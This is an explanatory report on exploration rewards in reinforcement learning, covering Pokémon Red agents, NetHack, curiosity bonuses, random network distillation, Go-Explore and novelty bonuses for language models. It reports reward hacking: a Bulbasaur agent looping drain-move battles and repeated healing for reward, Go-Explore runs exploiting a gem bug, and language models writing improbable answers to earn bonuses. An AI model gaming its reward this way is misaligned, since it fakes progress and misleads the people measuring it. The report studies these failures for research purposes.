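GamesRadar+ attributes the agent's trouble in the cave to its similar-looking passages. This is consistent with how the reward worked, because a passage that resembles an earlier one produces few new pixels. If that is the cause, the same measure rewarded moving water too much and progress through the cave too little. But Whidden changed the reward several times during training, so his results do not show how much each part contributed. Measuring that would require an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest the same.

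### A reward with four parts

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden and Rubinstein, ran a series of ablations with a simpler measure of novelty. Their agent earned its exploration reward for reaching new squares instead of seeing new screens. A square's coordinates stay the same when the water on screen moves, and every new square in a cave counts even if it looks like the last one.

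The full reward is R = R_event + R_nav + R_heal + R_lvl, and its parts are as follows.

- R_event = 2 for each completed event, such as winning a battle against another trainer or completing a step of a quest.
- R_nav = 0.005 for each square that the agent enters for the first time in an episode.
- R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP, where HP means hit points and the sum runs over the party. The agent receives it only when hit points rise.
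- R_lvl = 0.5 × min(L, (L − 22)/4 + 22), where L is the sum of the party's levels.

One event earns as much reward as 400 new squares. Restoring a single Pokémon from nearly zero to full health earns almost 2.5, more than an event. Each level adds 0.5 until the levels total 22, roughly enough to fight Misty, and 0.125 after that. The lower rate gives the agent less reason to spend time beating weak wild Pokémon.

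The agent learned with PPO, the algorithm that Trott and colleagues used in their mazes. It received a reduced image of the screen, a small map of the squares it had visited, the health and level of each Pokémon in its party, and a list of completed events. In the baseline experiment it began with Squirtle. Each episode had an initial limit of 10,240 steps, with one button press per step, and each completed event raised the limit by 2,048.

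Pleines and colleagues counted seven milestones, from reaching Viridian Forest to beating the thief in Cerulean City, which together cover about a fifth of the game. They trained each version five times and recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

### Squares visited and milestones reached

The table shows the averages for the human players, the baseline and four ablations.

| Player | Squares visited | Milestones, out of 7 | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City |
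| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled humans | 1,997 | 7.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Baseline, all four rewards | 4,275 | 4.19 | 99% | 85% |
| No level reward | 4,560 | 4.60 | 95% | 79% |
| No healing reward | 5,637 | 3.94 | 99% | 91% |
| Ten times the reward for squares | 3,284 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% |
| No reward for squares | 35 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The agent needed some exploration reward. Without one, it saw 35 squares and reached no milestones, even though it could still earn 2 points for every event. But once an agent had left home, the number of squares it visited was a poor guide to its progress. The agent with the tenfold reward covered 77 percent as many squares as the baseline but reached only a quarter as many milestones. Humans reached all seven milestones with fewer than half the baseline's squares. The agent without a healing reward visited the most squares but reached slightly fewer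 milestones than the baseline.

Pleines and colleagues report that the tenfold agent did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles and menus to save steps for finding new squares. Whidden's first agent, which was rewarded for new screens, ran from battles for much the same reason. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general risk of exploration rewards in games, where an agent may pursue the added reward at the expense of playing properly. They also note that little is known about how much such rewards change behaviour. In the tenfold experiment, the share of episodes that ended with a win over Brock fell from 99 percent to 4 percent, which gives a rough measure of the effect in one game.

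The milestone figures are stronger evidence than the counts of squares. Across runs, the standard deviation in milestones was 0.2 for the baseline and 0.1 for the tenfold agent, far less than the gap between the two agents. The standard deviations for squares were 1,406 and 364, so the baseline's lead of 991 could be partly chance. The published averages also come from whichever point in training had the best milestone count, which favors agents whose performance rose and fell.

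### What the length of an episode changes

An agent with ten times the reward for new squares visited fewer of them. This is probably because it had much less time, as only events extended an episode.

The published figures can be used to estimate how quickly each agent found new squares, though the calculation is this report's own. The baseline finished with 51.8 completed events and the tenfold agent with 16.4. The agent without an exploration reward finished with 13.4 although it hardly left home, so about 13 events were probably complete when the game began. That leaves 38 new events for the baseline and 3 for the tenfold agent. Adding 2,048 steps for each new event gives the baseline roughly 88,800 steps and the tenfold agent 16,400. At those lengths, the baseline found a new square about every 21 steps and the tenfold agent about every 5. If the initial events also extended the episode,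 the estimates become 27 and 13 steps, and the tenfold agent is still about twice as fast.

The tenfold reward therefore did make the agent explore harder, although the total number of squares doesn't show this. Comparing the baseline with humans also requires care, because humans took 16,842 steps on average to finish with Cerulean City, while the baseline could keep wandering for several times as long.

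The tenfold reward ranks the two behaviours correctly by the test from the first section. Counting only squares and events, the baseline's behaviour would earn about 291 under the tenfold reward, compared with 170 for the tenfold agent's. Winning battles opens new areas and gives the agent more time to explore them, yet the tenfold agent didn't learn to fight.

Discounting may explain this. Pleines and colleagues set γ to 0.997, which gives the agent an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If each agent collected its reward at an even rate, the discounted return would be about 3.5 for the tenfold agent and about 1.1 for the baseline. The extra time agents gain from events comes too late to add much to the return. The even rate is a crude assumption, but the calculation shows how a reward can favour progress over a whole episode and discourage it over the next few hundred steps.

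A longer fixed episode might have changed the outcome. The way to Mt. Moon opens only after the agent beats Brock, so with enough time the agent would run out of new squares on the near side and have to beat him to find more. Pleines and colleagues did not test this. They varied the length because, with a fixed one, all 32 parallel games restarted together and produced similar data, which they thought might make the agent forget what it had learned about other parts of the game.

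### Paid to heal

The healing reward caused a stall that did not involve exploration. When the agent started with Bulbasaur, it beat Brock in 95 percent of episodes but never reached Cerulean City. It had learned to fight Zubats, the wild bats of Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed and Zubat's Leech Life both drain an opponent's health to restore the user's own, so the battles were nearly endless, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur regained health. Before Bulbasaur could faint, the agent went to a Pokémon Center to earn another healing reward. It healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for the baseline.

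The formula rewards each gain in health but doesn't penalize losses, the same fault that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. Subtracting losses at the same rate would make the reward potential-based, apart from the discount factor γ, and the agent would no longer benefit from repeatedly losing and regaining health. But most battles would then bring a penalty, so an agent that has not yet seen the benefits of fighting might again learn to run away.

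In at least one of the five runs with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, the agent found an easier version of the loop. It fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town, then went home, where the player's mother heals the party. Without the healing reward, agents that started with Charmander reached Cerulean City in 88 percent of episodes instead of 53 percent. For agents that started with Bulbasaur, the figure rose from 0 to 26 percent.

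The reward was useful because an agent without it almost never visited a Pokémon Center, so after a blackout it had to walk all the way from Pallet Town again. Without the reward, the Squirtle agent still reached Cerulean City, but it beat Misty in only 7 percent of episodes instead of 27 percent. Healing mattered more later in the game, but the reward was easiest to exploit early on.

Removing the level reward, in contrast, did little harm. The agent's strongest Pokémon still averaged level 27, about the same as the baseline's. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on events, many of which are battles that raise levels anyway. It kept an average of 1.6 Pokémon instead of 3.5, as expected when catching them no longer earned a reward. It also reached the most milestones of any trained agent, 4.60 on average, but with five runs and a standard deviation of 0.7, this is not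 clearly better than the baseline.

### Charmander, the parcel and Bill's house

In one experiment, the agent could choose its first Pokémon. Squirtle is the best of the three against Brock, but the agent consistently took Charmander, which is the closest. Reaching Squirtle takes one more action, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more. Choosing a Pokémon immediately earns rewards for an event and for levels, so the agent took the one that brought those rewards soonest.

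The discount factor γ makes saving one step worth more to the agent than getting a stronger Pokémon. Delaying a reward of 2 by one step lowers its value by 0.3 percent, or 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2, but it takes more than 3,000 steps on average, and a reward 3,000 steps away is worth only 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00024. Arriving one step earlier therefore counts about 25 times as much as the difference between certain victory and certain defeat. The agent is correctly optimising an objective with a very short horizon, so better exploration would not change its choice. Pleines and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a Pokémon as one high-level action, which would make all three take equally long.

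This was also the only experiment to include the parcel errand. Pleines and colleagues started the other experiments after the errand because it requires backtracking, while the rest of the tested route needs little or none. That decision removed one of the places where a reward for new squares should fail most clearly. Yet the agent that had to deliver the parcel went on to beat Brock in 79 percent of episodes, and in 97 percent without the healing reward, so it must have completed the errand in most episodes. It probably succeeded because it earned the event reward for steps in a quest, even when it had already visited the squares on the way back. The designers had in effect marked the intermediate steps, as Ng and colleagues did with their flags.

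Marking the steps of a quest was not always enough for the agent to complete it. In Bill's house, the player has to complete three simple interactions in the right order, and leaving early resets them. One version of the agent, which played with faster text and no battle animations, visited the house in 71 percent of episodes but completed the quest in only 19 percent. An agent with a memory network reached Cerulean City less often, in 49 percent of episodes, but completed the quest in 48 percent. This suggests that the quest depended largely on a memory of what had just happened, which neither new squares nor a list of finished events provides.

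### Getting past the tree

No version of the reward got an agent past the tree outside the third gym. The baseline agent would also have had to catch a Pokémon that can learn Cut, because Squirtle cannot. Pleines and colleagues conclude that the problem needs an additional reward for the behaviours involved in using Cut, but warn that each new reward gives the agent something else to exploit.

Rubinstein's group accepted that risk and aimed for the whole game. *The Environment* explains that the group, too, started after the parcel, but with Bulbasaur or Charmander, to guarantee a Pokémon that could learn Cut. At first, a script taught the move and used it automatically. The group later removed this script, so the agent had to learn both steps itself. Other scripts still gave the player unlimited money, threw away surplus items, and taught and used certain other moves. The group reserved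 scripts mainly for steps that need human intuition, such as knowing what a move does from its name. One reply in the online discussion suggested that a language model could have handled much of the work with Cut. *On getting unstuck* reports that Anthropic's model Claude has since finished the game.

From time to time, the program also cleared its record of the squares the agent had visited and the characters it had met, while the game carried on. Squares the agent had visited long before could then presumably earn rewards again, so it would give up less reward by going back for something. The group introduced these resets to cope with very long episodes, each of which lasted for the whole game, and does not report how much they helped with backtracking.

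Even so, exploring did not keep the agents where they were needed. Part of the story takes place in a criminal gang's hideout under Celadon City. According to a reply in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters*, too few agents gathered there before the group gave key areas extra reward. They wandered the world collecting other rewards, or ended up fighting ghosts in a Lavender Town tower. According to *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the rewards for particular areas are the group's least favourite addition, but the group sees no way to remove them while the agent cannot understand the game's text.

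To keep the parallel games from drifting too far apart, the group saved the game whenever an agent completed a required objective and moved all the other agents to that point. This made training more stable, but because agents did not have to find their own way through every earlier stage, a win does not show that one agent explored the whole route unaided.

With these aids the agent finishes the game. *RL Algorithm and Policy* reports that its neural network has only about 5 million parameters, and *Actually Coding the RL System* says a training run with scripts takes about seven hours. The group had seen winning runs with each script removed individually, but had not yet achieved a stable run without any of them. The result shows that a small network can learn to play most of Pokémon Red, but not that novelty is enough to find the way, because the designers supplied much of the route through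 the rewards and scripts.

### Penalties for going in circles

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) worked on a much smaller part of the game. They trained separate agents to leave the player's house, to reach tall grass outside Pallet Town and to win the first battle against a rival. In early tests, their agents paced between two squares to collect a small reward for moving, or kept pressing the same button. One learned to save the game repeatedly, and Mudireddy and Patibandla then removed the menu buttons.

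The final reward gives points for new squares, new areas, tall grass and battles, and subtracts some for repetition. The agent loses a few points after more than three visits to a square and more after five. It also loses points for repeating a pattern of buttons or circling back to the same small area. A single walk back along a known path would not exceed the visit limit, so the design allows a detour, but an agent that had to cross the same bridge many times would be penalized. Larger penalties made training collapse because they outweighed everything the agent could gain.

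The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 percent to 4.7 percent. A loop was defined as more than ten visits to one square or more than 20 detected button patterns, which is close to the behavior the agent was penalized for, so the drop shows that the agent responded to the penalties. Mudireddy and Patibandla do not give success rates for agents trained without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the loops had hindered the actual tasks.

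In a separate test, the agent could see which squares it had visited. It then reached an average of 48.1 different positions per episode, up from 34.2, and its coverage of Pallet Town rose from 12 to 41 percent. The first figure rose by two-fifths while the second more than tripled, which is hard to reconcile, but both indicate that the agent can act on a reward for new squares more easily when it can tell which squares are new.

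The final agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 percent and won the battle in about half. Sometimes a person had to press a button to get through a dialogue. These tasks come before the point where Pleines and colleagues started their baseline, so the two systems' success rates can't be compared.

### Going down too soon in NetHack

A reward for getting further can also lead an agent to skip the preparation it needs. In NetHack, a text-based game, the player has to descend through a dungeon full of monsters. Tim Rocktäschel, who helped build a version of the game for training agents, says in TWIML AI's *Who is Tim Rocktäschel?* that the game's score combines the levels a player has descended and the monsters they have killed. He says an agent trained on such a reward attacks everything in its path and rushes down as fast as it can, without first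 trying to become stronger.

Depth resembles distance to the goal because the player has to go down, but it does not distinguish a character ready for the next level from one that will soon die there. Rocktäschel's team instead rewarded the agent for exploring, for searching for items and, most effectively, for learning how the dungeon worked. This approach is related to the curiosity rewards in the maze experiments. TWIML AI's *Dungeons, Dragons, and Deep Reinforcement Learning with Tim Rocktäschel* reports that the agents then went deeper, found secret doors, avoided dangerous monsters and ate to keep up their strength. Neither article gives figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

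This is the opposite of what happened in Pokémon Red, where too much reward for new places drew the agent away from the battles that would have strengthened it. Part of the difference is probably due to what counted as novel for each agent. An agent can reach a new square just by walking, but to earn rewards for learning how food or a monster works, it has to deal with things its survival depends on. Weakness also has different consequences in the two games. The baseline agent in Pokémon Red blacked out nine times per episode and carried on with the levels it had gained, but in NetHack a character's death ends the game.

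## Curiosity, random television screens and Montezuma's Revenge

A reward for learning how a game works, like the one Rocktäschel's team used in NetHack, needs a measure of what the agent does not yet know. The usual measure is prediction error: the agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and earns more the more wrong it is. Researchers call this reward curiosity. In a familiar corridor the agent predicts well and earns almost nothing, so it has a reason to go somewhere else.

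Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, defined the reward for a step as

r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers, called features, that a neural network computes from the new observation s′. Another network uses the previous observation's features and the action to compute φ̂(s′), a prediction of φ(s′). The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and η scales the reward.

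Pathak and colleagues use the example of leaves moving in a breeze to show why a curious agent should not try to predict the picture itself. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it would stay curious about the leaves forever and its exploration could stall. They sort the changes an agent sees into those it controls, those it cannot control but that affect it (such as a vehicle someone else is driving), and those it neither controls nor is affected by, like the leaves. Good features should include the first two kinds and leave out the third.

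To get such features, they train the feature network on a different task, predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. The leaves don't help predict the action, so the network doesn't need to encode them. This training could also leave out things that matter, such as a vehicle the agent doesn't control, because they don't help predict the action either.

Curiosity works surprisingly well in many games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features of this kind, the agents scored more points than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games, although they weren't trained on points. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games so that a player who looks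 for new things also makes progress. If so, good results in games don't show that curiosity would work as well in places that weren't designed for exploration.

### A television in the maze

The same study tested what happens when something in the environment is random. The agent started in a simulated maze of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the furthest room. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

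Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Features that leave out what the agent cannot affect do not solve this problem. The agent controls whether the channel changes, but not which channel comes next. A new picture is good evidence that the agent has just used the channel action, so recording the picture helps the feature network identify that action.

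As with the coin toss in the first section, the reward for changing channels never runs out. Burda and colleagues write the general form of the reward as −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the event, a standard measure of its randomness. An agent that maximises this reward looks for the most random events it can find.

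Suppose each press of a button makes a screen show heads or tails with equal probability, while a corridor always leads to the same room (the calculations here are the author's own). The agent's reward is its surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what it then saw. The best prediction for either side of the coin is ½, so every press earns 1 bit. If the agent expects the corridor's usual room with probability k/(k + 1) on visit k, it earns log₂((k + 1)/k) bits on that visit and a total of log₂(N + 1) bits over N visits.

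| Visit or press | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.58 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total after 1,000 | about 10 | 1,000 |

The screen is the better source of reward from the second visit on. Giving curiosity a small weight does not necessarily help. If γ is 0.99 and each bit earns 0.01, pressing the button forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. That is as much as immediately reaching a goal worth 1, and nearly three times as much as reaching it 100 steps from now. A smaller weight would make the goal more attractive than the screen, but would also shrink the reward for exploring the corridor that leads to the goal.

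### Traps in ordinary games

Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen the problem in their games, but it soon appeared in an environment without one. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes where one of the standard actions was to fire a gun. The agent trained with Pathak and colleagues' reward learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because it could not predict how each shot would change the picture.

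When there was no goal to find, this agent scored 72 on a measure of the area it covered, while an agent with no bonus scored 191. Removing the gun barely helped, as the curious agent then scored 87, against 217 without a bonus. Removing one distraction may simply leave an agent stuck on another. From the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that this one stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

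Another trap appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player looks for keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. The game became a standard test of exploration because a player may need hundreds of exact actions to get from one reward to the next. Researchers often run it with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the new one, so that an agent can't just memorise a sequence of buttons.

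Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation kept moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, because the game sometimes repeated its previous action instead. These repeats were meant to make the test fairer, but they had the same effect on the agent as a random television screen. OpenAI, where several of these researchers worked, compares an agent in this position to a gambler at a slot machine.

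### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda and colleagues still rewarded prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. They list four causes of error. The first, that the agent has seen too few similar examples, is the only one that indicates novelty. The others are a random outcome, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that failed to find the best model.

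Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The exploration reward is its error,

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers have no meaning in the game, but the error in predicting them is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar, because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those in its training data. Randomness in what happens next adds no error, since f always produces the same output for the same observation. The predictor can also represent f exactly if it has the same structure as f, which removes the third cause of error as well.

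To test this, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task and kept the rest of the method the same.

| Reward added to the game score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pitfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 33 | 0 |
| None | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

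In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with ordinary curiosity did worse than agents with none, while random network distillation beat the average human. Its best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Part of this success came from estimating the future values of the game's points and the novelty reward separately, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. The longer horizon for points greatly improved the score, but a longer horizon for novelty made it worse.

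OpenAI describes random network distillation as immune to the television problem. This is convincing for a television with a limited number of channels, because the predictor can learn the target's output for each picture, but less so for a screen of static, where almost every picture is new. Pathak and colleagues had already pointed out that static also traps an agent that counts the states it has visited. Whether random network distillation escapes depends on how well the predictor matches the target's output on pictures it has never seen, which the design alone does not guarantee. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration in the presence of such screens an open problem.

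The method also has trouble when the agent must plan ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room is behind two of the doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them instead of opening doors that are easier to reach and would give it points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance. They conclude that the method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that depend on each other over a long time.

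Once the agent in "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" had collected all the points it knew how to get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The paper suggests that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

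### Measuring novelty in steps

Savinov and colleagues gave their agent a novelty bonus only for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from those it remembered. Changing the television channel takes one action, so the new picture is only one step from the old one and shouldn't count as new, however surprising it is.

The agent has no map from which to count steps, so a network learns to judge them. Its training data are pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, which it has to classify as close together in time or far apart. During an episode, the program compares each new observation with up to 200 stored ones and combines the results into a score C, near 1 if the observation is within easy reach of memory and near 0 if it is not. The bonus is

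b = α(β − C),

where α sets its size and β its zero point. If the bonus is large enough, the observation enters the memory, which the program empties after each episode.

In the main experiments, agents had two minutes in a maze they had not seen before and earned 10 points each time they reached the goal. The agent in the last row of the table received a bonus for each new square it entered, as determined by its true coordinates.

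| Bonus | Distant goals | Mazes with doors | Area covered with no goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Reachability, network trained with the agent | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| New squares | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

Savinov and colleagues also covered a quarter of the agent's view with random pictures. All methods got worse, including the agent rewarded for new squares, whose bonus does not depend on the picture. When the screen showed static that changed by itself at every step, that agent's score and the better reachability agent's score both fell by 32 percent, probably just because the static made the maze harder to see. When the agent could switch among 30 pictures, the score fell by 56 percent for the reachability agent and by 34 percent for the agent rewarded for new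 squares. The reachability agent may still have been somewhat drawn to the screen. But the agent with no bonus also did worse with the switchable pictures than with the static, so the extra useless action may have been part of the cause.

A reachability bonus does not solve the problem of walking back from a key. For episodes of fixed length, Savinov and colleagues set β to 0.5, so an observation close to those in memory gives a bonus of about −0.5α. If the way back looks the same whether or not the agent has the key, the agent receives this penalty at every step.

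### Rewarding progress

Another remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong. In the corridor and screen example, this reward is the drop in surprise from one visit to the next. The agent earns 1.00 − 0.58 = 0.42 on its second visit to the corridor, and less each time after that. It earns nothing at the screen, where its best prediction never improves.

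Rewarding an agent for improving its model deals directly with randomness, but the agent has to know how much the model has improved. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues saw no computationally feasible way to measure that, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to the idea with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, and cites neuroscience findings that people track their own learning progress as they explore.

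The total reward for progress is also limited. In the corridor, the drops in surprise can never add up to more than 1 bit. A designer wants the reward to run out once the agent has learned everything there, but this causes trouble if the only way to something new leads back through the corridor.

### When the novelty runs out

*Go-Explore* describes this failure with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. By chance, it first explores half of the western maze, then later switches to the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze would still give plenty of reward, but the path to it no longer gives any, and the agent has probably forgotten the route. The paper calls this detachment, because the agent has lost contact with the frontier of what it has explored.

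Restoring rewards after a while, as Rubinstein's group did in Pokémon Red, gives the agent a reason to return. But the paper warns that the agent may then repeat the same cycle.

Even an agent with a reason to return to a place it already knows may not get there, because learning agents usually explore by adding some randomness to everything they do, including on the way back. The paper calls this derailment. More randomness helps the agent explore once it has arrived, but makes it less likely to arrive. If a route takes 200 exact moves and one move in 100 is a random mistake, the agent completes the route in about 13 percent of attempts. If one move in 20 is a mistake, it succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. These figures are this report's own calculation and assume that any mistake ruins the attempt.

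### Return first, then explore

The Go-Explore algorithm separates the two activities. In its first version, it repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a cell from an archive of places it has reached. A cell is a group of similar game states, and cells that the agent has seldom visited are more likely to be picked.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, by loading a saved copy of the game.
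3. From there, it explores with random actions for 100 frames, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, with a saved game and the actions that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, it replaces the old record.

The program forms cells by shrinking the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treating identical images as the same place. This phase uses no neural network. The archive prevents detachment because it keeps the western frontier however long the search spends in the east, and loading a saved game prevents derailment. Like novelty search, the algorithm archives stepping stones, but here they are places in the game from which it can continue directly.

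The result is a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to play reliably with sticky actions. The network starts near the end of a recorded game and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording. The program then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the network can play from the beginning. Training with a single recording worked in only 40 percent of attempts, but all five attempts with ten recordings succeeded.

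In *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues improved the algorithm and tested it on more games. The table shows mean scores after the second phase, except for the one search that found no points.

| Version and cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, shrunken screens | 43,763 | no points found |
| 2019, game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
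| 2020, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The best earlier score in Montezuma's Revenge under comparable test conditions was about 11,600, and the human world record is about 1.2 million. No earlier algorithm had scored any points in Pitfall under those conditions.

The choice of cells made a large difference, as the choice of descriptor did in novelty search. With "game knowledge", a cell records the room and the agent's position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys the agent holds. Being in a room with a key then counts as a different place from being in the same room without one. The same change fixed the novelty reward in the locked-room example. In Pitfall, many places look almost identical, so shrinking the screen put places that required different actions into the same cell. The 2020 version adjusted how much it shrank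 the screen as it explored, and then scored points even without game knowledge.

High scores did not always mean progress. In 2019, 57 runs with shrunken screens solved the first level. In 51 of them, the best recording used a bug that let the player stay in the treasure room while new gems kept appearing. The researchers removed these recordings before the second phase.

A robot task in the 2020 paper tests the explanation more directly. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and received a reward only for success. An agent with a novelty bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames, but never earned the reward and found only a fraction of the cells. It did not even learn to grasp the object reliably, although it received a bonus for touching it. The cells therefore do not explain the difference in results. But only Go-Explore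 could load saved states, so the experiment does not show how much of its advantage came from returning first and how much came from returning perfectly.

### The objection to saved games

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether loading saved games was fair, since other agents had to cope with random events throughout training and reach every place by playing. Loading a saved state is also impossible for a robot in a real building.

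*Go-Explore* answers that most robots train in simulators, where states can be saved, and that only the final policy needs to work under random conditions. Since the game was deterministic in the first phase, the algorithm could also have returned to a state by replaying the recorded actions, but loading a saved state reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. These arguments are a good defence for tasks with a simulator, and the paper limits its claims to tasks that allow deterministic training.

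The paper also describes a case where the method would fail, in which the agent has to cross a busy highway and there is a bridge further along. If the traffic is the same in every attempt, the search will eventually find a moment to run straight across. That route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. Once the traffic varies, no policy can run across safely and the agent needs the bridge, but the second phase has only bad examples to learn from. Recordings of more varied routes could help if some of them use the bridge.

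Ecoffet and colleagues later responded by removing the need for saved games. They trained a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a chosen cell as its goal and plays its way there. They report that it can handle random events throughout training and makes exploration more efficient. This shows that an agent can return to a cell before exploring without loading a saved state. But the scores in the table come from versions that did load saved states, so they don't measure how well the method would work without them.

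### Exploration bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. A survey passage in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty, rare outcomes, answers with a different meaning, and errors in random network distillation.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that curiosity and random network distillation are awkward at this scale because they need extra networks. It uses the model's own hidden states instead, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts such a bonus for groups of answers to the same prompt. The program turns each answer into a direction in a space of 256 dimensions, and an answer earns more if few others point the same way. In a simplified version, suppose seven answers point one way and an eighth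 points in a perpendicular direction. With a smoothing constant of 1, each of the seven earns 1/(7 + 1), or 0.125, and the eighth earns 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. (The example is the author's own.)

The eighth answer may be a new idea or it may be nonsense, and this bonus alone cannot distinguish the two. A language model can produce unpredictable text as easily as the agent in the maze could change channels. *CDE* (2025), which rewards a model for answers to which the model itself assigns a low probability, warns that without a limit the model may learn to write improbable answers of poor quality, so it caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. The cap keeps the bonus from dominating, but if wrong answers earn exactly zero, they also get no bonus, so curiosity cannot help the model reach its first correct answer.

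*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates exploration from training the final model, called the student. It applies random network distillation to hidden states while a model practises mathematics problems. The student did better than the base model even when the novelty bonus had a very large weight. This is encouraging because too large a novelty reward ruined the Pokémon agent's progress. But a model trained without any bonus might also beat the base model, so this is a low standard.

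Returning to an earlier point is also easier for a language model that only writes text, since its unfinished answer is a complete record of what it has done. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes tree search, in which the model tries several continuations from key points in an answer. This resembles Go-Explore's return to a saved game. Returning is harder when the model uses tools, because it may be impossible to unsend a message or restore a deleted file.

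Prediction error, which can send an exploring agent into unfamiliar rooms, can also be used to penalize unfamiliar answers from a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a program picks the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. When N is large, the program may pick an answer that the reward model has scored too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error from random network distillation to penalize answers unlike those the predictor was trained on, and reports that this can work.

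## Language-model agents that fix on a visible goal

Since 2025, language models have played several Pokémon games from start to finish. In some of their stalls, the model repeatedly tries to go straight to a goal it can see, like the agent at the wall in the first section. The cause can't be the same, because a language model receives no reward for closeness or novelty while it plays, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Any pull towards the goal has to come from how the model reasons and which parts of the screen influence its next action. The similarity to the earlier cases is therefore an analogy that needs its own evidence, and most of the available evidence comes from viewers' reports of single runs.

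### How Claude plays Pokémon Red

Claude Plays Pokémon is a livestream run by David Hershey of Anthropic, in which successive versions of Claude have attempted Pokémon Red. The model plays through a harness, the software that gives it observations, tools and memory. A 2026 blog post, *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes the simple harness that Hershey released as open source. At each step, it takes a screenshot, reads some facts about the game from the emulator's memory and sends both to Claude, which replies with an action. The livestream's harness added files for notes, navigation tools and, for a time, a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play.

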